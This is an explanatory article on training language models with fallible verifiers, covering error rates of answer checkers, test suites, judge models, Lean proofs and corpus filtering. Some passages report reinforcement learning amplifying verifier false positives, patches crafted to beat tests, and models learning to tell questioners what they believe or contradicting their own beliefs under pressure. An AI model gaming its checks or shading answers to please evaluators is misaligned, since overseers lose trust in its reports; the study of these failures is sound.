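# Training language models on verified truth when verifiers are fallible

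## What training on verified truth means, and where a verifier enters

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns from examples, mostly text written by people, and much of that text is wrong. Training on verified truth is the proposal to check statements and answers first, so that the model learns only from those that pass. The verifier is whatever does the checking. It can be a person, a program that compares an answer with a key, a suite of tests for computer code, a proof checker or another language model. All of these make mistakes, so whether the proposal works depends on how those mistakes affect the model.

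### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text, the corpus, from web crawls, books and articles, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the resulting model as having "broad but unspecific capabilities". It can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions.

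Fine-tuning does that, with thousands to millions of examples that pair a question x with a response y. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes as the sum, over the tokens of the response, of −log π(next token | question and response so far), where π is the probability the model assigns. The sum shrinks as the model assigns the recorded response a higher probability. The formula doesn't account for whether a response is true, so training makes the wrong responses in the set more likely in the same way as the right ones.

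In reinforcement learning the model, now called the policy, writes its own answers, and a reward makes some of them more likely in future. The older version relies on human feedback: people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual recipe, the policy produces a group of answers to one question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then computes for each answer

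advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.7. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

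Actual recipes have more steps than these. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes six stages in training an open model: pretraining, "mid-training," extension to longer texts, fine-tuning, learning from preferred and dispreferred answers, and reinforcement learning. It also notes that most developers who release a model's weights don't disclose the corpus or much of the recipe. As a result, outsiders usually can't tell what anyone checked.

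### Why copying people copies their mistakes

A model can state a falsehood because it learned badly. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812, which is too small by a factor of about ten. More training or a larger model tends to fix that sort of error. Other falsehoods come from learning the training text well. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, a common claim in human text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely under the distribution of text the model learned from.

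They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories from health to conspiracies, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of them, and a human participant on 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The larger models did better on control questions that had the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them, which is the best evidence that the false answers came from imitation rather than confusion about the format.

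The 58% does not measure performance in everyday use, because Lin and her colleagues removed questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then used what they had learned to write 380 more. The scores are also five years old, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) reports that most leading models now do well on truthfulness benchmarks. But the mechanism comes from the training objective, which has not changed. A pretrained model that predicts human text perfectly will also predict the errors in it.

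### The verifier and its two kinds of mistake

A verifier's false positive rate, α, is the share of wrong items it accepts, and its false negative rate, β, is the share of right items it rejects. Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, combines the two into one score. The table shows how a verifier with α = 10% and β = 20% sorts 1,000 statements, 700 of which are true.

| | True (700) | False (300) |
|---|---|---|
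| **Accepted (590)** | 560, rightly accepted | 30 false positives |
| **Rejected (410)** | 140 false negatives | 270, rightly rejected |

About 5% of the items the verifier accepts are false. That figure depends on both the verifier and the base rate, which is the share of items that were true before checking (70% in the table). If a verifier with the same error rates checks 1,000 answers to hard problems, of which only 100 are right, it accepts 80 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so more than half of the "verified" set is false.

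The kind of error a verifier makes depends on how it works. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when its answer key has "1/2". A test suite accepts a broken program if the tests miss the fault. A judge model, which is a language model used as a verifier, can assess free text that no simple program could, but it has a language model's weaknesses. Lin and colleagues built an early judge model by fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. It agreed with human evaluators 90–96% of the time on answers from models whose output it had not seen in training.

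Estimating α and β requires correct verdicts to compare with the verifier's. These usually come from a gold set, a sample labelled more carefully than the verifier labels it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the procedure for a judge model. People and the judge label the same items. The share of human-approved items that the judge accepts estimates 1 − β, and the share of human-rejected items that it rejects estimates 1 − α.

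Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if an analyst treats them as the truth, the two rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotators, not with the facts. The analyst can correct for this when the human error rates are known and when judge and human err independently, both among true items and among false ones. The second condition is strong, since a false answer that sounds plausible may well fool both. *TruthfulQA* gives some idea of how often people err. Two outside researchers checked samples of its questions, and their verdicts differed from the reference answers in 6–7% of cases. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these differences were the outsiders' own mistakes.

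### Three places where a verifier can act

The earliest point at which a verifier can enter is the training corpus. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a paper on how to build and govern AI systems that avoid falsehoods, suggest giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts and less to unreliable pages, adding new and more accurate text, and attaching people's ratings of truthfulness to existing statements. Elon Musk has announced a more drastic plan, in which a model rewrites the corpus before the next model learns from it. The research organisation LawZero would instead keep unproven claims and record who made them. A corpus is far too big for people to read, so the verifier has to check each text with little computation, and such checks are often crude. Making the verifier stricter also tends to produce more false negatives, each of which removes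 something true that the model might have learned.

During fine-tuning, the verifier selects training examples. The sets are small enough for people to check at least part of them, and bad examples remain in the data, so a later audit can find and remove them.

When a verifier rewards answers instead of filtering a fixed dataset, the answers it checks change during training, because reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever earns reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that the method amplifies everything the verifier accepts, including false positives. A type of wrong answer that is accepted only occasionally at the start can become common by the end. An error rate measured on a fixed sample of answers may therefore be a poor guide to the verifier's accuracy later in training.

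Training "only on verified truth", taken literally, would require a verifier at all three places. RLVR, which underlies most open reasoning models, uses one at the last, after the model has already learned from a great deal of unverified text.

### True data, true statements and honest statements

People who want a model trained on truth may want its training data to be true, the model to say only true things, or the model to say only what it believes. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others.

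When Evans and colleagues asked GPT-3 from Oxford where the closest supermarket was, it answered that it was on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That is probably true somewhere in the United States, but it was false in Oxford. A sentence can be true where it was written and false where a model repeats it, so training only on true sentences would not prevent this kind of error. It also would not teach the model when to say "I don't know", because people write that about gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's.

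Evans and colleagues define the other two aims. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only when S is true. It is honest if it states S only when it believes S. They also call a system undeluded if it believes S only when S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A system with no beliefs that makes no statements has all three properties, so we also need to require some usefulness. *TruthfulQA* counts "No comment" as truthful, so it scores informativeness separately. GPT-3's answers were truthful 58% of the time, but both truthful and informative 21% of the time.

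Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard because checking honesty requires finding out what a model believes. It is not clear how to do that or, for some systems, whether it makes sense to ask. They also point out that if training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the statement. Later evidence suggests that improving one of truthfulness and honesty need not improve the other. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often contradicted their own beliefs when pressured to do so.

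A verifier of answers sees only the answer, so it can reward truthfulness at best. A human verifier does not reliably reward even that. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" earn the same reward on every question that the questioner judges correctly, so training gives the model no reason to settle on the first. Adding more such questions would not help, because the two policies differ only where the questioner is wrong, and there the second earns more reward.

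### Standards of truthfulness, and who sets them

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, since nobody can demand that a system never be wrong. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. The definition refers to likelihood because evaluators do not know the truth either and can only judge how likely a statement is to be false. Under this definition, a system is not negligent if it repeats sources it had good reason to believe. On questions that evaluators cannot settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues propose penalising confident answers in either direction and accepting almost any answer that carries an honest caveat.

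Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote *TruthfulQA*, used this standard for a different purpose. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, written while Hilton was at OpenAI, argues that building truthful models is good practice for aligning far more capable systems, meaning making them do what people intend. A negligent falsehood is a clear case of misalignment because the developers do not want it and the model is able to avoid it, yet it happens anyway. In both problems, rare failures matter and simple human approval is likely to be an inadequate training signal. Hilton saw signs of that inadequacy in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited sources. Hilton's provisional target was an assistant for which 99.9% of unhedged claims in ordinary use are not negligent falsehoods, and which 90% of AI researchers could not get to state one within ten messages.

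Hilton concedes that such work looks a lot like ordinary product improvement, so others might do it anyway and it might attract money to building bigger models, but replies that purely commercial work would have paid much less attention to human feedback and especially to negligent falsehoods. That reply was a guess about an industry at an early stage. The stronger part of the case is that this practice shows where human checking fails while the stakes are low, and a fallible verifier is good enough for that purpose.

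Critics of *Truthful AI* objected to the word "truth". They argued that an institution can measure only whether statements pass its own procedure, not whether they are true, and that a developer who trains a model against that procedure gets one that is good at passing it. A sixteenth-century society using these methods would have built a system that recommends leeches for fever. From the outside, the intended outcome has the same form as one in which the process has been captured, since both require statements to satisfy some process. The only difference is whether one approves of the process. One critic feared that official certification would be worse than having no standard, because people would trust the certified system more.

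Evans and colleagues had already raised this danger, writing that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors". They propose permitting dissent with a caveat, keeping verdicts open to revision, and having several evaluating bodies or a decentralised one. In the discussion that followed, one of them added that capture is a matter of degree, and that most of what people ask, about science, engineering or a particular doctor or flat, is hardly political. This seems right, within limits, so the objection does not defeat the whole project. It is strongest where a question is contested and the verifier's errors all lean the same way. A critic also doubted that the damage would stay in the contested areas, because a model that learns to satisfy a slanted evaluator might learn a slanted aim and carry it into answers that nobody thought to check. Whether models generalise this way is an empirical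 question.

There are three difficulties to test. Verifiers make errors, and an error that only slows learning in one setting may ruin the model in another. Some questions, like how common life is in the universe, have no verifier, so a model trained only on checked answers would have no training data for them. Finally, a model may learn its verifier's biases along with its knowledge, so even a verifier with a low average error rate could bias the model.

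## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

Published error rates for verifiers are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Many audits examine only the outputs a verifier rejected, or only those it accepted, and report the fraction it misjudged. This fraction is neither α nor β, and it varies with the base rate. Some of the best-known figures are fractions of this kind, although the direction of the errors is usually clear.

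### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a model's response, tidies it and compares it with a key. Most of its mistakes are false negatives. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four answers to each of about 250,000 maths problems and ran them through Prime Verifier, a widely used checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models reviewed these rejected answers and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right, so Xu and colleagues counted those rejections as mistakes. They read 200 of these cases themselves and disagreed with the models on one.

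The 38% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers as the paper's abstract presents it, so β must be much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so if the checker rightly accepted most of the rest, β was roughly 10%. Gupta and Joshi give a similar figure, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

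The most common cause of mistaken rejections in the *TinyV* data was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. The share of rejections that were mistaken also varied by source, and was more than half on CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without anyone labelling answers. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites, so the name of a library is not enough to identify a verifier. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the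 failures. The acceptance rates don't give β for real answers, because a model doesn't produce every rewrite equally often.

Xin also tested for false positives by changing correct answers by one. Three checkers rejected every altered answer. The fourth tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every altered answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its average false positive rate of 16% on this test therefore doesn't describe its behaviour on either small or large numbers. The same checker returned no verdict on about 13% of the harmless rewrites. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have a perfect α.

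When a rule-based checker accepts an answer, the answer is usually right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that for three popular checkers, more than 99% of accepted answers were right. Their weakness is recall, the share of right answers they accept (1 − β), which fell to 0.78 on a hard maths dataset. Gupta and Joshi report recall between 0.35 and 0.58 on general-science questions, so a checker used there would reject around half of the right answers.

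### Test suites

The usual error of a test suite is a false positive. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ later added about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang sampled programs from a small model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This is a share of accepted programs, so it isn't α either.

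The share of rewarded programs that fail the added tests also only approximates the share that are wrong, because the added tests have faults of their own. When Zhang trained the model with the original tests as the reward, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the added tests. Zhang examined all of them under written rules and found that 47.6% were wrong. For the rest, the added tests were at fault, the program had run out of time, or the cause remained unresolved. The faulty tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or expected a different convention. Zhang's first estimate was 69%, and it dropped to 60% and then 48% as the review turned up more faults in the tests. So we can't measure how often a looser verifier is wrong by simply treating a stricter verifier's results as the truth.

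Errors were far more common on tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky, where 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The errors were also persistent, because a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests passes it every time.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of larger software tasks taken from real repairs to open-source projects. An automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. These figures count tasks whose tests can be beaten deliberately, and ordinary wrong patches presumably pass less often. In the same audit, a language model wrote new tests to catch the wrong patches, but 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. Whether tests tend to accept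 wrong patches or reject correct ones therefore depends on who wrote them.

### Judge models

Judge models often lean towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi collect three results with both error rates available, which is enough to calculate Youden's index.

| Verifier | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Judge model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

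The first two rows come from the same study, so they are comparable. The judge accepted a third of the wrong answers and rejected more right ones than the simple checker did. The reward model's results show that not every verifier errs towards accepting answers, but the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to catch than a model's natural mistakes.

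An average α can also obscure a judge's worst failures. Some judge models accept answers with no content, and larger judges are not reliably safer. Such answers are rare in an ordinary sample, so accepting them barely changes the average. This is a reason to test a judge on deliberately bad answers as well as typical ones.

Judges do worse on hard questions, and there they make the opposite error, rejecting right answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. The judges recognised right answers much less well on hard problems than on easy ones. In the result that Gupta and Joshi quote, false negatives rose from 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems to 49% on the hardest. This seems to be because a judge tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers. In a sample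 of wrong rejections on hard problems, 39% contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Using a stronger judge helped little on hard maths problems. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, levelled off at about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Proof checkers

The strongest verifiers are proof checkers. In Lean, the most widely used one in AI research, people or models write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in the software.

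*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a recent bug in the kernel itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes another bug, since fixed, that let through at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without an ordinary kernel check. Such bugs are rare. The more important limit is that the kernel certifies only the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original question into that statement.

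The translation can contain errors that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something else. The translator may also leave out a condition or write contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such faults on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a machine could prove that the statement was defective, for example by finding a counterexample. Neither number is an error rate, because the variants overlap, one statement can set off several warnings, many warnings are harmless, and more than half of the 398 came from a single benchmark.

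Defects of this kind can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two proof-writing models on 20 problems with proven defects, and neither model solved any. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. Scores can rise when the formal statement is weaker than the original. Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the problem Erdős had meant. Every step of the proof was valid, but if we want to know whether the system answered Erdős's question, the acceptance was a false positive.

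Language models can help find such mismatches, but only as a first filter. On a test set of problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean proof's validity does not depend on the written proof, so a mismatch need not cast doubt on the result. But it leaves the written proof unchecked, which matters if a developer wants to train on that proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports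 a milder mismatch. Anthropic's formal proof establishes exactly the intended theorem, but some of its intermediate results are narrower than those in the cited papers or use different definitions. Asher's comparison did not establish a mathematical error in either the formal proof or the papers.

Formal checking also gives some idea of how often human checkers of mathematics err. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest exercise so far, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents under human direction produced 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, notes that the team found a fault in a published argument for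 one key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to prove it by another route. Mathematicians had relied on the faulty argument, though the theorem is true, as *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains. Training a model on the published proof would therefore have taught it faulty reasoning, even though training it on the theorem alone would have taught it something true.

### Everyday facts and their answer keys

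Most facts can't be checked by running code or writing a proof, so a verifier has to look them up. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how well people do this. It describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two annotators answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of those questions and matched the answer key on 94.4% of them.

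Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were errors by the automatic grader, which rejected correct answers. Another 13 were mistakes by the third annotator, who answered incompletely or contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 came from real faults in the dataset, such as an ambiguous question, reputable sources that disagree, or more than one correct answer. Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate of their answer key at about 3%. The annotators were not professional fact-checkers, but agreement on ordinary claims is probably still lower, because these questions were chosen to have a single indisputable answer and two people had already agreed on each one.

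Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cleaned the same dataset and removed more. From a pool of 1,218 questions, they removed 8.3% because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed, then 3.9% of the rest because numerical answers from the sources were too far from the key. Not all of the removed questions had wrong keys. The higher rate may also be partly due to how they built the pool, since they had earlier favored questions that leading models got wrong. A model that answers correctly will be marked wrong if the key is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects for bad keys. A developer who trains on problems that the current model fails will also select for bad keys.

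The grader has to interpret even a good answer key. One SimpleQA question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the key says 200. A model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Haas and colleagues found that the automatic grader judged approximate answers like this one inconsistently, and they rewrote the numerical keys to state an acceptable range.

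Answer keys also inherit errors from the reference works behind them. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for facts in English Wikipedia that another passage contradicts. In one case, a French nobleman received a title in 1515 according to one piece of evidence, but a table dated the title's creation to 1492. Their system, CLAIRE, searches Wikipedia for conflicting passages and has a language model assess them. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of the conflicts, or 3.3% of the sample (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

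This figure is a minimum for contradictions, since CLAIRE can miss some, but it doesn't measure how much of Wikipedia is false. One of two conflicting passages may well be right, and an error that no other page contradicts isn't counted. The contradictions also affect datasets built on Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, other evidence in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. Whether a checker accepts such a claim can depend on which page it reads.

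CLAIRE, itself a search-based checker, gave 44 warnings, of which 21 were false alarms. On a harder test set, it gave a randomly chosen contradicted fact a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for automatic verdicts but accurate enough to help people decide what to check. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than without it.

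### Building a gold set

This suggests measuring a verifier on the material it will check instead of borrowing a published rate. The first step is to draw a gold set from both the accepted and the rejected items. Suppose a verifier accepts 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and careful labelling of a sample from each group shows that 5% of the accepted answers and 60% of the rejected ones are wrong. The verifier has then accepted about 400 of the 1,600 wrong answers, so α = 25%, and rejected about 800 of the 8,400 right ones, so β is about 9.5%. An auditor who looked only at the accepted answers would see a 5% error rate and might miss that the verifier accepts a quarter of the wrong answers.

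The second step is to put an interval around each rate. Xin uses the Wilson interval, which behaves well when errors are rare. If the verifier makes mistakes on a share p of n labelled items, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose the gold set contains 500 wrong answers and the verifier accepts 10 of them. The estimate of α is 2%, with an interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the verifier accepts one of 50 wrong answers, the estimate is the same, but the interval widens to 0.4% to 10.5%. Even a verifier that accepts none of 500 wrong answers may have an α of up to 0.8%.

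The formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. Many of the 2,821 programs in Zhang's audit were answers to the same few tasks. Treating them as independent would give an interval of roughly 46% to 49% for the share that was really wrong. Zhang resampled whole tasks instead and got 36% to 61%. A gold set with many different questions gives a more precise estimate than one of the same size with many answers to each question.

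Labelling is the expensive part, and leaving it to a panel of language models is risky because models tend to make the same mistakes. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Xu and colleagues required the models to agree, which makes each reported error more credible but tends to undercount errors because it misses those on which the models split. Xin avoids labelling by building test items whose status is known in advance, but this method finds only the errors that someone thought to include.

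The third step is to break the rates down by topic, format and difficulty, because a verifier's errors tend to cluster. One answer checker's errors clustered around large numbers, and MBPP's around leaky tasks. The breakdown leaves few gold examples in each group. If 500 wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic has only 25, and a verifier that accepts none of them could still have an α of 13% on that topic. It therefore makes sense to label more answers where errors are suspected or would do the most harm.

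### Why the measurement has to be repeated

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an error rate measured at the start of reinforcement learning may not last. One of their judges, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, so α rose from 32% to 83%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer from the stronger model, its J would be no more than 0.17. The pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas. Weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, but a strong model that misses a case early on will usually build a consistent, well-organised argument on that mistake.

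This comparison is between different models, not between early and late versions of one model in training, and the judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that do have a key. The evidence from training itself is mixed. Zhang tracked the share of rewarded programs that were wrongly rewarded in three small models over 400 training steps. The share stayed flat in two models and fell in the third. In the *TinyV* experiments, the share of questions on which the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer rose to about half by the end of training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model was exploring new answer formats, but this share is cumulative, so it could only rise. The more useful figure is the average share of all answers that were false negatives over the course of training, which was about 20%.

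Drift is not inevitable, then, but the training run itself offers no substitute for measuring again.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer can observe during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, because reward can rise while correctness falls. Detecting them requires outside information about which answers are correct. In practice, the developer needs to draw a fresh sample of the model's own answers at intervals, label it as carefully as the first gold set, and estimate α and β again.

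### What to report

Studies rarely describe their verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors, so Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a reporting protocol. They recommend that researchers name the verifier, its version and its settings, including how it extracts answers, and state how often it returns a verdict. Researchers should also report α and β, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They should test false positives and false negatives separately, and probe any judge model with adversarial answers.

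Under the protocol, researchers should also audit the answer key, release their code and the verifier's individual verdicts, and break results down by problem and category. They should repeat the experiment on more than one family of models and include benchmarks published after the model's training data ends, since a model may have memorised older ones. They should also record a trusted "oracle" reward alongside the reward used in training, so that readers can see whether the two diverge. This is likely to be the most expensive item outside mathematics and code, because someone has to supply correct verdicts on answers the model produces during training.

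## Filtering or rewriting a training corpus for truth

The most literal way to train on verified truth is to check every claim in the corpus and keep only those that pass. A developer who knows the verifier's two error rates can estimate how much of the filtered corpus would be false. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 claims, 90% of them true, and the verifier's error rates are α = β = 10%. It keeps 810,000 true claims and 10,000 false ones, so about 1.2% of the filtered corpus is false, down from 10%.

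If only half of the claims are true, the same verifier keeps 450,000 true claims and 50,000 false ones, and 10% of what it keeps is false. In general, with a base rate p, the claims that pass have

false ÷ true = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [α ÷ (1 − β)].

The second bracket depends only on the verifier, and here it is 1/9. The filter divides the ratio of false to true claims by nine, whatever the ratio was before, so it is weakest where claims are most disputed. It is probably even weaker there, because the calculation holds the error rates at 10%, and verifiers tend to make more mistakes on hard questions.

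### Adding a second verifier

One remedy is to keep a claim only if two verifiers accept it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table shows results for the corpus in which 90% of claims are true, when both verifiers have error rates of 10%.

| | True claims kept | False claims kept | False share of kept claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 810,000 | 10,000 | 1.2% |
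| Two, independent errors | 729,000 | 1,000 | 0.14% |
| Two, half of errors shared | 765,000 | 5,000 | 0.65% |
| Two, identical errors | 810,000 | 10,000 | 1.2% |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the extra check removes nine-tenths of the remaining falsehoods but also another 81,000 true claims. If their errors are identical, it changes nothing, although a developer who sees the verifiers agree may trust the result more. Two judge models probably fall between these cases, because they often share mistakes. A check that uses different evidence, such as running a calculation that a judge model has only read, is more likely to be independent.

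The difference is larger on disputed material. When half of the claims are true, the false share falls from 10% to 1.2% if the errors are independent, but stays at 10% if they are identical.

### What the filter throws away

The single verifier in the first example rejects 180,000 claims, half of which are true. Random mistakes might do little harm to well-known facts, because web text repeats most of them many times and some copies would survive. But a systematic error can remove every copy, and a rare fact may appear only once, so even a random mistake can remove it.

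The developer loses more true text by filtering whole documents. If an article makes 20 claims, all true, and the verifier wrongly rejects each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, all 20 pass only 12% of the time. A rule that drops any document with a rejected claim would therefore delete most accurate articles of that length. Cutting only the rejected sentences keeps the rest of the article but leaves gaps in its reasoning.

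A lot of useful text also doesn't consist of claims that anyone could confirm. Novels describe events that never happened. A proof by contradiction starts by assuming something false, and an essay that refutes an error has to state the error. A diary may accurately record a conversation that nobody else heard. A strict filter rejects all of this text, but if the developer loosens the filter to admit unconfirmed text, the model is no longer trained only on verified truth.

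A filter that relies on expert consensus would also remove minority findings that later prove right. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed stress and acid. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005, but a consensus-based verifier in the early 1980s would have rejected their papers and kept the textbooks that contradicted them. Most claims that contradict a consensus are wrong, so such a verifier could have a low error rate and still remove some of the most valuable papers in the corpus.

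Finally, a model's training data needs to include people's false beliefs. If the data never mentions the belief that broken mirrors bring bad luck, the model can't explain the superstition or detect when a user's question assumes it. Recording who made a claim instead of deleting the claim would avoid this loss.

### Does removing bad text make a better model?

The best-controlled evidence concerns toxic text rather than false text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models, each with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained every model on the same cleaned web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25% of the total.

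Models trained on 4chan data generated more toxic text but were easier to correct afterwards. On one test, the toxicity score rose from 41 without 4chan to 50 when it made up 10% of the corpus. Li and colleagues located the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushed the activity away from it while the model generated text. A weak push lowered the score to 36 for the model trained on clean text and to 16 for the model trained on 10% 4chan. Training on preferred and dispreferred answers lowered the scores to 39 and 27, respectively. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same, at 39 and 38. With the push, the benefit of including 4chan shrank when it exceeded 10% of the corpus.

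Their explanation is that a model needs examples of toxicity to form a distinct internal representation of it, which is easier to suppress without damaging anything else. They also cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

It is an open question whether this carries over to falsehood, which is harder to detect than toxicity. A model can usually recognise a toxic post by its wording, but a false date looks like a true one, so the model can learn that it is false only if other text contradicts it. Still, the result undermines the assumption that removing bad text must improve the final model, at least when later training can deal with the bad behaviour.

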